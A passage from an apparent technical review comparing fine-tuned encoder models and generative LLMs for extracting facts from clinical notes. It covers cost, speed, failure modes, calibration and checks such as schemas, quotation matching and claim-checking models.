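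Many of the encoders that lost to generative models are several years old. BioClinicalBERT, which Hu and colleagues used to find entities, dates from 2019, and UTH-BERT from 2021. In the Brazilian study, mmBERT scored nearly 7 points higher than the best of the older clinical encoders. That is about as large as the generative models' lead in the Japanese study, so a newer encoder might have closed much of that gap. The LLaMA and Llama models in these studies are also dated.

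**Errors in the reference answers.** Hu and colleagues checked 40 sentences from each dataset and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%. The models had identified some entities that the annotators missed. With this many errors in the reference answers, a one-point difference between models means little, even if it is statistically significant. In the German emergency study, two annotators marked the same 20 notes and agreed with an F1 of only 0.56 when both the label and the exact boundaries had to match. They then wrote clearer rules for the remaining notes.

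### Speed, cost and running the model locally

Hu and colleagues ran all their models on the same type of graphics processor, a high-end NVIDIA card with 80 GB of memory. The times per note below are averages over all 175 test notes.

| | BERT | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at the main site | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| F1 on i2b2 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Processor hours for training | 97 | 39 | 274 |
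| Seconds per note | 1.7 | 8.9 | 45 |
| Electricity for 175 notes (kWh) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Hu and colleagues calculated that BERT was 5 to 28 times as fast as the LLaMA models. The 70-billion-parameter models also needed two processors instead of one. The difference in speed is small for a single note, but at these speeds, 800,000 documents, about as many as the University of Debrecen processes in a year, would take BERT about 16 days and LLaMA-3-70B nearly 14 months.

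LLaMA-3-8B is a reasonable compromise. It achieved nearly three-quarters of the larger model's gain over BERT on i2b2 in about a fifth of the time per note. It trained faster than BERT because it made two passes through the training notes instead of 20. Training with LoRA took about 32 GB of memory, whereas full fine-tuning of a similar model requires 140 GB.

Commercial models have a different kind of cost, because the hospital pays for each note. De Almeida and colleagues measured what GPT-5's reasoning added, at November 2025 prices:

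| Reasoning effort | F1 | Seconds per note | Cost per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.660 | 18 | $9.57 |
| Low | 0.683 | 81 | $39.83 |
| Medium | 0.691 | 116 | $84.01 |

Going from minimal to medium effort improved F1 by 3 points but made each note almost nine times as expensive to process. Processing 800,000 notes at medium effort would cost about $67,000. The researchers tried high effort too, but stopped because it was too slow and expensive. mmBERT was more accurate, and they ran it on a desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card.

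In the test on forum posts, Baroian recorded run times of 2 seconds for the smallest encoder, 143 seconds for the largest encoder and 819 seconds for the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

A team can choose a model on privacy grounds before it considers cost. De Almeida and colleagues tested only encoders on their second, private set of notes from breast cancer patients, to avoid sending the notes to an outside company. The German emergency team kept all its processing on the hospital's own servers for the same reason.

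Generative models can also run locally. The German team ran Mistral-Nemo on the same servers, and Han and colleagues fine-tuned and ran their generative models on local machines. For the runs with the longest outputs, they used two to four processors with 48 GB of memory each. A hospital can keep its records in-house with either kind of model, but an encoder needs much cheaper equipment.

### The newest models

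No published study appears to compare a fine-tuned encoder with the leading generative models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4, on extracting facts from clinical notes. The most recent leading model in the comparisons here is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Han and colleagues published their study in November 2026 but tested only open models, and Llama 3.3 scored highest.

Tests of newer models have not settled the question. The stroke registry study included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with similar results for both. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested models from mid-2026 on auditing health records. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.703 across four kinds of answer, including those for records that were ambiguous or lacked the information. Auditing requires judgement about a whole record, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would extract a list of drugs.

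On some simple, well-structured reports, both kinds of model may have little room to improve. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of studies on breast cancer pathology reports, cites an accuracy of 97.4% for a fine-tuned encoder and 96.1% for a prompted version of GPT-4. Human annotators in the GPT-4 study reached 95.4%. The two models worked on different tasks, and the review warns against comparing their scores directly.

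Longer notes with many labels leave more room for improvement, and newer generative models may well do better on them. But even a very capable model cannot apply an annotation team's unwritten rules unless the prompt explains them or includes enough examples. Scoring it strictly against the team's annotations could therefore underestimate how well it reads the notes.

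## How do encoder models fail, and do their scores give warning?

An encoder can miss a drug, label it wrongly or mark the wrong stretch of text, though it cannot invent one. Its errors look just like correct output. Each label comes with a probability, so a hospital could accept the labels with high probabilities and send the others to a person. This works only if wrong labels tend to get lower probabilities than right ones, which is often not the case on unfamiliar notes.

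### Missed facts and wrong labels

If an encoder tags "bisoprolol" as O, the drug is missing from the output and a reader has no reason to go back to the note. Even on familiar notes, the simpler version of Berzi and colleagues' Hungarian system missed about 3% of drug mentions. Generative models also omit facts without warning. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), one filled in a fixed form for 199 cases and failed to record 485 correct items. For 382 of these (79%), it left the concept out instead of entering a wrong value.

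In an assertion error, by contrast, the model finds the right span but gives it the wrong status. Conditions that a doctor only suspects are especially hard to label. A rule-based classifier in *ClinicalBench* (2026) made 20 errors in a test sample. In 11 of them, it marked a condition as "possible" because of nearby words such as "likely" or "concerning for", although doctors judged the condition to be present. Generative models also do worse on uncertain findings. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, tested GPT-4.1 on 100 chest X-ray reports. GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.80 for findings that were definitely present and 0.42 for uncertain ones. An encoder learns from its annotators which findings count as "possible", so if they label "likely" inconsistently, the encoder will also label it inconsistently.

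### Rare labels and small groups of patients

High overall accuracy can hide complete failure on a rare label. Only about 1% of the problems in the i2b2 notes belong to someone other than the patient. A classifier could attribute all of these to the patient and still be about 99% accurate if it got everything else right. Kocaman and colleagues count only 148 examples of another rare label, "conditional", which covers problems such as breathlessness on the stairs.

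Some tasks have hundreds of rare labels. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* (De Angeli, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used nearly 2 million pathology reports from six American cancer registries. The reports fall into 639 tumour types, 127 of which have fewer than ten examples. With so few examples, a model tends to memorise the wording of those reports. The classifier in the study was an older kind of network than BERT, but any model that learns from examples has this problem.

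The same arithmetic applies to groups of patients. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the records, and its notes differ because many of its consultations go through an interpreter. If recall is 0.70 for this group and 0.91 for everyone else, overall recall is still about 0.90. A hospital would notice the difference only by measuring each group separately. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* compared groups in a cancer registry and found similar results across ethnic groups and between the sexes. That is reassuring for pathology reports, which are fairly uniform, but less so for notes that record what patients say.

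### Words that belong to several mentions

An ordinary tagger gives each word one tag, so it cannot represent some common phrases. *GapDNER* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Severe joint, shoulder and upper body pain", which describes three symptoms that share the words "severe" and "pain". A tagger can mark the whole phrase as one problem or mark fragments of it, but it cannot return "severe shoulder pain". De Almeida and colleagues use separate yes-or-no labels, which let a word be part of a drug and a problem at once, but not part of two problems.

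*An Effective Transition-based Model for Discontinuous NER* (2020) found that such broken-up mentions made up around 10% of mentions in three datasets, two of clinical notes and one of patients' forum posts.

One solution is to label pairs of words instead of single words. In Yang and colleagues' system, one label marks "severe" and "pain" as the first and last words of a symptom, and others mark the fragments and gaps in between. The program then traces every valid path from the first word to the last. The example has eight tokens, counting the comma, so the model fills in a grid of 64 cells instead of assigning eight tags. A generative model can write out "severe shoulder pain" directly, but Yang and colleagues say large generative models were still far behind specialised systems on this task in 2025.

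### Learned shortcuts

A model can do well in training by learning a pattern that happens to work there. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes an encoder that finds biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that guide treatment. In "ER positive breast carcinoma", "ER" refers to a biomarker, the oestrogen receptor. The encoder also tagged "ER" as a biomarker in "severe chest pain admitted to ER", where it means emergency room. It seems to have relied on the abbreviation and made too little use of the words around it.

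Encoders can also learn shortcuts from templates. Many notes contain a pre-filled checklist of symptoms that the patient denies, and staff don't always update it. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) used a small Llama model to look for bowel symptoms in notes from a Texas health system. Instructing the model to rely on the doctor's narrative over the checklist raised recall from 0.715 to 0.755 but lowered precision from 0.706 to 0.625. An encoder trained on such notes could easily learn to rely on the checklist, because "denies" would appear so often next to these symptoms, and users couldn't correct it with an instruction.

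Placeholders replace names and other personal details in the MIMIC notes, which creates another artificial pattern. Sounack and colleagues blame these placeholders for older clinical encoders' poor results at finding personal details in realistic text. Their figures only partly support this, since ClinicalBERT, which was trained on MIMIC, scored 0.742, and BioBERT, which was not trained on hospital notes, scored 0.743. A better example is the newer *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025), a version of the general-purpose encoder ModernBERT trained further on MIMIC-IV notes, research abstracts and medical codes. It scored 0.444 on the same test, compared with 0.783 for ModernBERT itself, though other differences in training may have contributed.

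### Unfamiliar notes

Distribution shift is a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on. Hu and colleagues' unseen-hospital results showed that it can hurt encoders more than fine-tuned generative models, and a Japanese study shows which errors increase. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) had models find disease names in published case reports and in progress notes. They fine-tuned a BERT encoder and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one type of document and tested them on both. They gave GPT-4o only instructions and one annotated note, without fine-tuning. The table gives F1 for exact matches.

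| Training text | Test text | BERT | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Case reports | 0.737 | 0.784 | 0.534 |
| Case reports | Progress notes | 0.598 | 0.698 | 0.499 |
| Progress notes | Progress notes | 0.797 | 0.819 | 0.562 |
| Progress notes | Case reports | 0.555 | 0.672 | 0.544 |

On unfamiliar text, BERT lost 14 points in one direction and 24 in the other, while Llama lost 9 and 15. GPT-4o lost only 2 to 4 points but started much lower, so BERT still scored higher than GPT-4o, by 10 points in one direction and 1 in the other.

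BERT found 70.7% of the diseases in the unfamiliar progress notes, and Llama found 68.9%. BERT did worse overall because it raised more false alarms. Only 51.8% of what it returned was right, compared with 70.8% for Llama. It tagged "platelets" and "tumour markers" as diseases and sometimes returned only part of a phrase. Its accuracy also varied more from one doctor's notes to another's than Llama's did.

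The progress notes were written for the study by ten doctors, who each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases in the style of their own hospital notes, so they are not real records. Two annotators agreed on only 70% of the exact spans in a sample, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion, but the drop in BERT's score is still too large to dismiss.

Training on varied text seems to help. The encoder in *Generalizable and automated classification of TNM stage from pathology reports* was trained on reports from more than 500 sites and performed consistently across institutions. *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification for [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT reports* describes a model that also worked at a second hospital with a different reporting style. Both models assign a cancer stage or similar category to a whole report, which is easier than finding every disease name in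 a note.

### Notes longer than 512 tokens

BERT and most of the early clinical models based on it can read at most 512 tokens at a time, because BERT learns a separate vector for each position in the text and has only 512 of them. Software therefore has to cut longer notes into pieces. If the heading "Family history" is in one piece and "MI at 52" is in the next, the encoder cannot connect them. At least a quarter of the notes in Hooman and colleagues' study had 880 tokens or more, and the longest had 5,110.

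Longer inputs are also expensive. Attention compares every token with every other, so 8,192 tokens need 256 times as many comparisons as 512. ModernBERT, released in 2024, reached 8,192 tokens with three main changes:

- *Rotary position embeddings* replace the fixed list of position vectors. They rotate each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position, so a comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them.
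- *Flash Attention* calculates the comparisons in small blocks and never stores the full table, which saves memory.
- In two-thirds of the layers, each token attends only to nearby tokens.

The two clinical versions from 2025, Lee and colleagues' Clinical ModernBERT and Sounack and colleagues' BioClinical ModernBERT, have this same limit but were trained further on medical text. Sounack and colleagues tested how well several encoders could decide, from whole hospital notes, which of 14 characteristics applied to the patient.

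| Encoder | Longest input (tokens) | F1 on whole notes | F1 on X-ray sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 512 | 0.258 | 0.950 |
| Clinical-BigBird | 4,096 | 0.265 | 0.940 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 | 0.464 | 0.952 |
| ModernBERT (general) | 8,192 | 0.484 | 0.940 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 0.549 | 0.937 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 0.581 | 0.951 |

The newest model more than doubled ClinicalBERT's score on whole notes but scored about the same on single sentences. BigBird also takes long inputs but barely beat ClinicalBERT, so a long input is not enough by itself. Even the best score in the table is too low for unsupervised use. The full record of a hospital stay can also easily exceed 8,192 tokens.

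### Labelling and relabelling

People have to label the examples for fine-tuning, which takes longer when the fact is rare. In Hooman and colleagues' study, a clinician reviewed 583 notes for seven findings but found a family history of bowel cancer in only 18. At that rate, collecting 200 notes with that history would mean reading about 6,400.

Existing registry codes and rule-based labels can reduce the work of annotation. Cancer registries already have staff who code every report, so De Angeli and colleagues could train on 1.5 million reports without new annotation. In *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*, rules assigned provisional labels to CT reports and people then corrected the labels. Both methods can pass on errors. Registry codes, for example, describe the patient's whole case and may not match an individual report.

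When clinical practice changes, an encoder needs new labelled examples to cover new drugs and abbreviations. If the labels themselves change, existing examples may also need relabelling. Berzi and colleagues' system, for instance, has a single label for drugs that a patient has stopped or never took. To separate the two, someone would have to re-read 4,735 annotated mentions, which would take about 39 hours at 30 seconds each. With a generative model, a hospital could change the instruction in minutes, though it would still need labelled notes to test the result. Jiwani and colleagues found that retraining their encoder on its mistakes brought less and less improvement, and they call relying on retraining alone a "perpetual catch-up cycle".

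### Choosing a threshold

A hospital doesn't have to accept the most probable label. It can flag every note in which the probability of a fact is above a threshold, and a lower threshold finds more facts at the cost of more false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 notes mention a particular drug allergy:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 |
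| Notes flagged | 200 | about 327 |
| Allergies missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 20 | about 131 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With the lower threshold, staff check 127 more notes and find 16 more allergies, or about one for every eight extra notes. The extra checking is probably worthwhile for allergies, even though F1 is much lower.

A score threshold can also determine which results need a human check. The cancer registries in De Angeli and colleagues' study require 97% accuracy from software. Using labelled reports, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which at least 97% of the accepted answers were correct. Registry staff can code the rest by hand. To reduce overconfidence, the researchers trained 1,000 models and then taught a single model to reproduce their averaged probabilities. At the same accuracy target, this single model could handle an additional 3.3% of reports when classifying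 tumour type.

Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. *CLIN-LLM* used it with BioBERT to predict diseases from symptoms and sent about 18% of cases to an expert. That share alone doesn't show how many errors the model made in those cases or in the rest.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the labels to which it gives a probability of about 0.9, about 90% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by probability, often 15 of them, as in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), and calculate

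ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average probability. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.95, of which 54 are right (0.90), and 40 at 0.70, of which 24 are right (0.60). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Neural networks often give probabilities that are too high. De Angeli and colleagues point to the training labels, which mark one answer as 100% correct even when the report is ambiguous. The cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, so training keeps raising that probability.

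*Temperature scaling* is a simple correction that divides all the scores by a number T before the softmax, as the temperature setting does in text generation. Researchers choose the T that minimises the loss on labelled examples the model did not train on. For "Metoprolol", the illustrative tag scores of 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0 gave B-drug a probability of 0.93. With T = 2, this falls to 0.67, but B-drug is still the most probable tag. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a generative model, Mistral, from 0.13 to 0.05 on 300 invented cases of mouth disease, while accuracy stayed at 77.7%.

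### When the score gives no warning

The encoder that labelled the emergency room as a biomarker assigned that label a probability of 0.999. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would lower this only to about 0.97. Jiwani and colleagues at the company ConcertAI tested several ways to remove such errors. They trained encoders on the company's records and applied them unchanged to MIMIC-III.

| Method | False biomarkers removed | True biomarkers lost | False tumour types removed | True tumour types lost |
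|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0% | 6% | 41% | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 1% | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2% | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Separate error filter | 88% | 6% | 87% | 2% |

For biomarkers, the threshold removed only correct answers. The error filter worked much better because it also used the probabilities of neighbouring words. Words such as "positive" next to a real biomarker had a small probability of being part of it, whereas the words around a mention of the emergency room had none. However, the filter needs thousands of labelled errors for training. The false examples closely resembled real entities, so a threshold would probably do better on ordinary errors.

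Calibration and thresholds depend on the notes used to set them. Suppose the hospital with 200 allergies in 10,000 notes shares its software with a clinic where 20 notes in 10,000 mention the allergy. If the model still finds 90% of those notes at the higher threshold, with about 20 false alarms, precision falls from 0.90 to 0.47 only because fewer notes mention the allergy.

Unfamiliar wording does more damage. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured its effect outside medicine in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift*. They trained a BERT encoder and a small generative model, Qwen, to find names in company filings, then tested both on news and tweets. They measured how well the models' scores warned of errors using AUROC, the probability that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

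| Test text | BERT recall | BERT ECE | BERT AUROC | Qwen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings (familiar) | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| News | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Tweets | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

On familiar text, BERT's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones very well. On news and tweets, they did so only slightly better than chance, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) had improved. BERT's average confidence must have fallen along with its accuracy, which keeps the ECE low even when individual probabilities barely indicate which answers are wrong. A hospital that monitored only the ECE would miss this problem.

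### Confidence in generative models

A generative model offers several signals:

- *Token probability* is the average probability of the tokens in an answer, usually the geometric mean. If a drug name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, the score is 0.79.
- *Stated confidence* is the model's own rating, for instance from 1 to 5.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match. Five extra answers make the process about six times as expensive.
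- *Semantic entropy* measures agreement in meaning. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose a model gives five answers, each worded differently. Four mean that the patient stopped metoprolol, and one means that the patient continues it. If we count each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61. If we group the answers by meaning, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. If all five answers were "continues", the entropy would be zero even if the patient had stopped, so this method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

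Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of token probability, one for the whole output and one for only the extracted name. The whole-output version gave better warning of errors on familiar filings (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.80), but the name-only version did better on tweets (0.72 against 0.63), probably because the brackets and field names around a name still have a probability near 1 when the text is unfamiliar. Agreement between repeated answers was much better calibrated than the names' token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12 compared with 0.36 to 0.41. But on unfamiliar text, the model could give the same wrong answer every time.

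In medicine, calibration depends heavily on the type of document. Shrestha and Kim found that GPT-4.1's token probabilities were mostly too low on official drug labels and too high on X-ray reports, so a temperature fitted to the drug labels would have worsened calibration on the reports. They also set a threshold meant to keep errors below 10% of the accepted findings. On the reports, it sent 59% of GPT-4.1's findings to a person for review but only 20% of Llama 4 Maverick's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Every uncertain finding from both models went to review. Even then, 12% to 13% of the accepted findings in the test data were wrong, above the 10% limit.

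Other results are also discouraging. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model judged whether patients could stop a drug. Its confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, and letting it abstain helped only slightly. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, on much harder biomedical questions. Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's internal states to predict whether its answer is right. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the AUROC of such classifiers fell by 0.095 on average when the text was no longer worded like a textbook, and it fell most on text written like clinical notes.

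Fine-tuning doesn't reliably improve calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration early and late in fine-tuning for 216 combinations of model, dataset and signal, and found that it got worse in 110. Few of these changes were statistically significant, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model should measure its calibration again. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

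### Looking for missed facts

Most of these scores apply to what a model has extracted, so a missed fact has no score to check. An encoder does give every O tag a probability, but nearly all words are correctly tagged O, and a missed drug may also be tagged O with high probability.

Hooman and colleagues looked for misses among their Llama model's uncertain "no" answers. They flagged 571 answers, of which 53 (9.3%) were misses. Judging by their recall and precision figures, about 6% of all "no" answers were misses, so the flagged answers were only slightly more likely to be wrong. The flagged answers also included only about a quarter of all misses. An automated second check of the flagged answers recovered 5 of the 53 misses and added 35 false alarms.

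To measure misses reliably, people have to read a random sample of the notes in which the model found nothing. This is slow when the fact is rare. In the allergy example, the higher threshold leaves 20 missed allergies among 9,800 unflagged notes, so a reader would have to read about 490 notes to find one.

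## Can a generative model be held to the source text?

An encoder can only return words from the note and labels from a fixed list. Software can impose similar limits on a generative model, or check its output afterwards.

| Method | What the software does | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Permits only values that fit a schema or list | Labels and codes that do not exist | A wrong value from the list |
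| Quotation | Searches the note for the words the model gives as evidence | Facts with no basis in the note | A genuine quotation that the model has misread |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt | Some answers from memory | Outdated passages, and facts the search missed |
| Revised prompt | Passes on new instructions, without checking anything | Some errors, with no guarantee | Any kind of error |
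| Claim checker | Has a second model compare each statement with the record | Many unsupported statements | Statements the checker misjudges, and most omissions |

### Restricted output

Developers often ask a generative model to fill in a form instead of writing prose. A schema defines the form's fields and the values each one may take. A drug's status, for example, might have to be "current", "stopped" or "not documented". The program enforces the schema while the model generates its answer. At each step it gives every token that would break the schema a probability of zero and rescales the others:

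P′(i) = P(i) / Σⱼ P(j)

where the sum runs over the permitted tokens only.

Rescaling never changes which permitted token is most probable. In the earlier illustration, a model summarising the invented note gave "continues" a probability of 0.57, "stopped" 0.35 and "started" 0.08. If a schema rules out "started", "continues" rises to 0.62 and "stopped" to 0.38. The answer fits the schema, but the wrong word is still the most likely. A schema can also cause an error if it requires an allergy entry and has no option for "not documented", because the model must then fill in the entry even when the note doesn't mention allergies.

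Restricted output can also fail outright. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) restricted the output of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which occasionally repeated a meaningless phrase until it reached its length limit. The software then retried at a higher temperature.

Range checks catch some extraction errors and miss others. *Dementia-R1* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to extract three dementia scores from the notes of a South Korean hospital. One of them, the Global Deterioration Scale (GDS), runs from 1 to 7. In one note, the model took the GDS value from the Barthel Index, a measure of independence in daily life that appeared on the same line. A range check would reject a Barthel score of 14 copied this way, but would accept one from 1 to 7.

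Another note gave the result of a word-fluency test as "8 / 30 secs". The model recorded this as 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a memory and thinking test scored out of 30. A range check would accept that value, although it makes a patient with possible dementia look unimpaired.

### Quotations and string matching

A developer can also tell the model to give the exact words that support each fact. A program then searches the note for those words and rejects the fact if it cannot find them. This is called string matching. Here are five facts that a model might extract from the invented note ("Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. Metoprolol 25 mg stopped last week; start bisoprolol 2.5 mg."):

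| Extracted fact | Quotation | Does the program find it? | Is the fact right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting bisoprolol 2.5 mg | "start bisoprolol 2.5 mg" | Yes | Yes |
| Has chest pain | "chest pain" | Yes | No |
| Had a heart attack at 52 | "MI at 52" | Yes | No |
| Currently takes metoprolol | "Metoprolol 25 mg" | Yes | No |
| Allergic to aspirin | "allergic to aspirin" | No | No |

The check removes the invented allergy but accepts three wrong facts that have genuine quotations. Quoting whole sentences would help a human reviewer, who would see at once that "Father had MI at 52" is not about the patient. The program would still accept the wrong fact, because it compares characters, not meaning.

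An encoder has the same weakness, since it can mark a genuine span and give it the wrong label. A quotation check therefore removes much of the encoder's advantage in extraction. Any invented evidence fails the search, leaving the risk of misreading, which both kinds of model share.

A strict matching rule rejects correct facts that the model has reworded, while a loose one accepts words that the source uses about something else. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, used a program that looked first for the exact phrase, then for the same words in the same order within a sentence, and finally for the same words anywhere in the report. It matched 1,352 of 1,517 extracted events. A person had to review the other 165, which included harmless changes such as "PET/CT" for "positron emission tomography/computed tomography".

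Before searching, the program removed phrases such as "history of" that the prompt had led the models to add. In the invented note, "history of MI" would therefore match the father's "MI". The manual review covered only events the program had failed to match, so it could not have caught such an error.

Matching parts of words is riskier still. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026), a study of letters to insurers, reports that "citalopram" triggered a false alarm because the letter contained "escitalopram". Partial matching could also hide a real error. If a letter names citalopram but the record lists escitalopram, a related antidepressant with different doses, a simple search of the record will find "citalopram" inside "escitalopram" and miss the error. Searching for whole words avoids the problem.

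Some hospitals give the quotation to the reader to check, instead of to a program. After studying how trainees edit AI summaries, NYU Langone began linking every fact in a summary to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A reader who follows the link can confirm an error such as the father's heart attack much more quickly.

### Three audits that found little fabrication

Noroozizadeh and Weiss had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, list the events in ten published case reports on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. None of the 1,517 events was invented. If the events were independent, this would put the true rate of invention below about 0.2%. However, they came from only ten reports, so they may not be independent. The reports were also edited articles, whereas ward notes are often hurried and contradictory.

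The same models missed many of the events that clinicians had marked in 40 case reports. DeepSeek-R1 found 79% of them, Llama 3.3 found 76% and GPT-5 found 93%. Two clinicians who marked the same five reports matched on only 68% of events, so some of these misses are differences of opinion. For the events the models found, the median error in timing was 24 hours for Llama 3.3, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 for GPT-5. Noroozizadeh and Weiss conclude that the main problem is often a wrong time for a real event, not an invented event.

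Kim and colleagues checked one score in each of 600 notes and found 11 errors:

- In three, the model invented a value although the note only named the test.
- In four, it missed a value that was there.
- In four, it took a value from the wrong scale. "GDS" can also stand for the Geriatric Depression Scale, for example.

Three invented values in 600 notes is a rate of 0.5%. A model can invent a score only where the note has none, so the rate among those notes must be higher. The task was also narrow. It covered three well-known scores at one hospital, where clinicians usually write them as a name followed by a number.

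Awan and Raza studied longer text, the prior authorisation letters that American insurers often want as justification for an expensive treatment before they agree to pay for it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one letter for each of 45 made-up patients. The prompt supplied the diagnosis, the requested drug and dose, and the full history of earlier treatments. Awan and Raza found no confirmed clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters.

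They compared only five of the letters with the source in detail. Finding no errors in five letters is compatible with errors in up to 45% of all letters, so most of the reassurance rests on less thorough checks of the others. They also warn that the risk is probably higher when records are incomplete and the model has to fill gaps.

About half of the letters by Claude and Gemini included billing codes for the treatment, although the prompt apparently supplied only a diagnosis code. If so, the models must have produced the billing codes from memory. Awan and Raza did not include billing codes among the five types of hallucination they looked for, and they do not report whether the codes were correct. Even correct codes would be hallucinations if the source text did not contain them.

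These results are compatible with the much higher rates in earlier studies, such as the one in which GPT-4 added something unsupported to 42% of emergency summaries. Many of those additions filled gaps in the note or supplied routine follow-up advice. The tasks in the audits were less likely to prompt additions, because the models were listing events, copying a score or arguing from a complete set of facts.

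### Retrieval and revised prompts

A patient's record may be too long for a prompt. With retrieval, a search program selects the passages most relevant to a question, and the generative model answers from those. The search usually relies on encoders. Chung and colleagues use encoders to find the facts in the record closest to the question and then rerank them, much as the SNOMED CT linking systems do with codes.

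The search results limit the information the model can draw on. Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting they varied. Accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware could handle. If 20 old notes list metoprolol and only the latest note records that the patient stopped it, a search that returns ten passages could easily miss that note.

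Even if the search finds the latest note, the model still has to give it more weight than the older ones. Changing how the prompt presented dates and ordered the facts made little difference in this study, and Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the model made little use of either. Copied text makes the problem worse, because an outdated statement may appear in many notes. The model can also still choose the wrong retrieved item. For SNOMED CT codes, retrieval removed almost all the non-existent codes but left many wrong ones.

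Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy but gives the weakest guarantee. The emergency summaries came from a prompt that told GPT-4 not to add anything. Worked examples may help more than prohibitions. When Noroozizadeh and Weiss removed the examples from their prompt, the share of events that Llama 3.3 found fell from 76% to 64%. Removing the opening line about the model's role, or the instruction to split up lists, changed that share by one percentage point or less.

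A new instruction can also make a model stricter without making it more accurate. In their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues gave an LLM judge 300 short clinical texts, about half of which contained one error that doctors had labelled. When they told the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged more of the texts with errors (96.8%, up from 87.8%) but also more of the correct texts (72.9%, up from 52.8%), much as an encoder would if its threshold were lowered.

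### A second model that checks each claim

A claim checker uses the methods of measurement as a safeguard, before a doctor sees the text. The system that Chung and colleagues built at Stanford works in four steps:

1. A generative model splits the summary into short statements.
2. It splits the patient's earlier notes into facts in the same way.
3. For each statement, the search program retrieves up to 50 of these facts.
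4. The generative model compares the statement with the facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

One AI summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing machine because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the patient needed the machine for a procedure. The checker labelled the summary's statement "not supported". String matching could easily have missed this error, because the breathing machine and the septic shock were both real and only the connection between them was wrong.

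To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements from the hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority verdict became the reference. In the first version of the paper, the system matched this reference on up to 92.7% of sentences in AI-written summaries. The 93.2% that Fox and colleagues cite comes from the published version.

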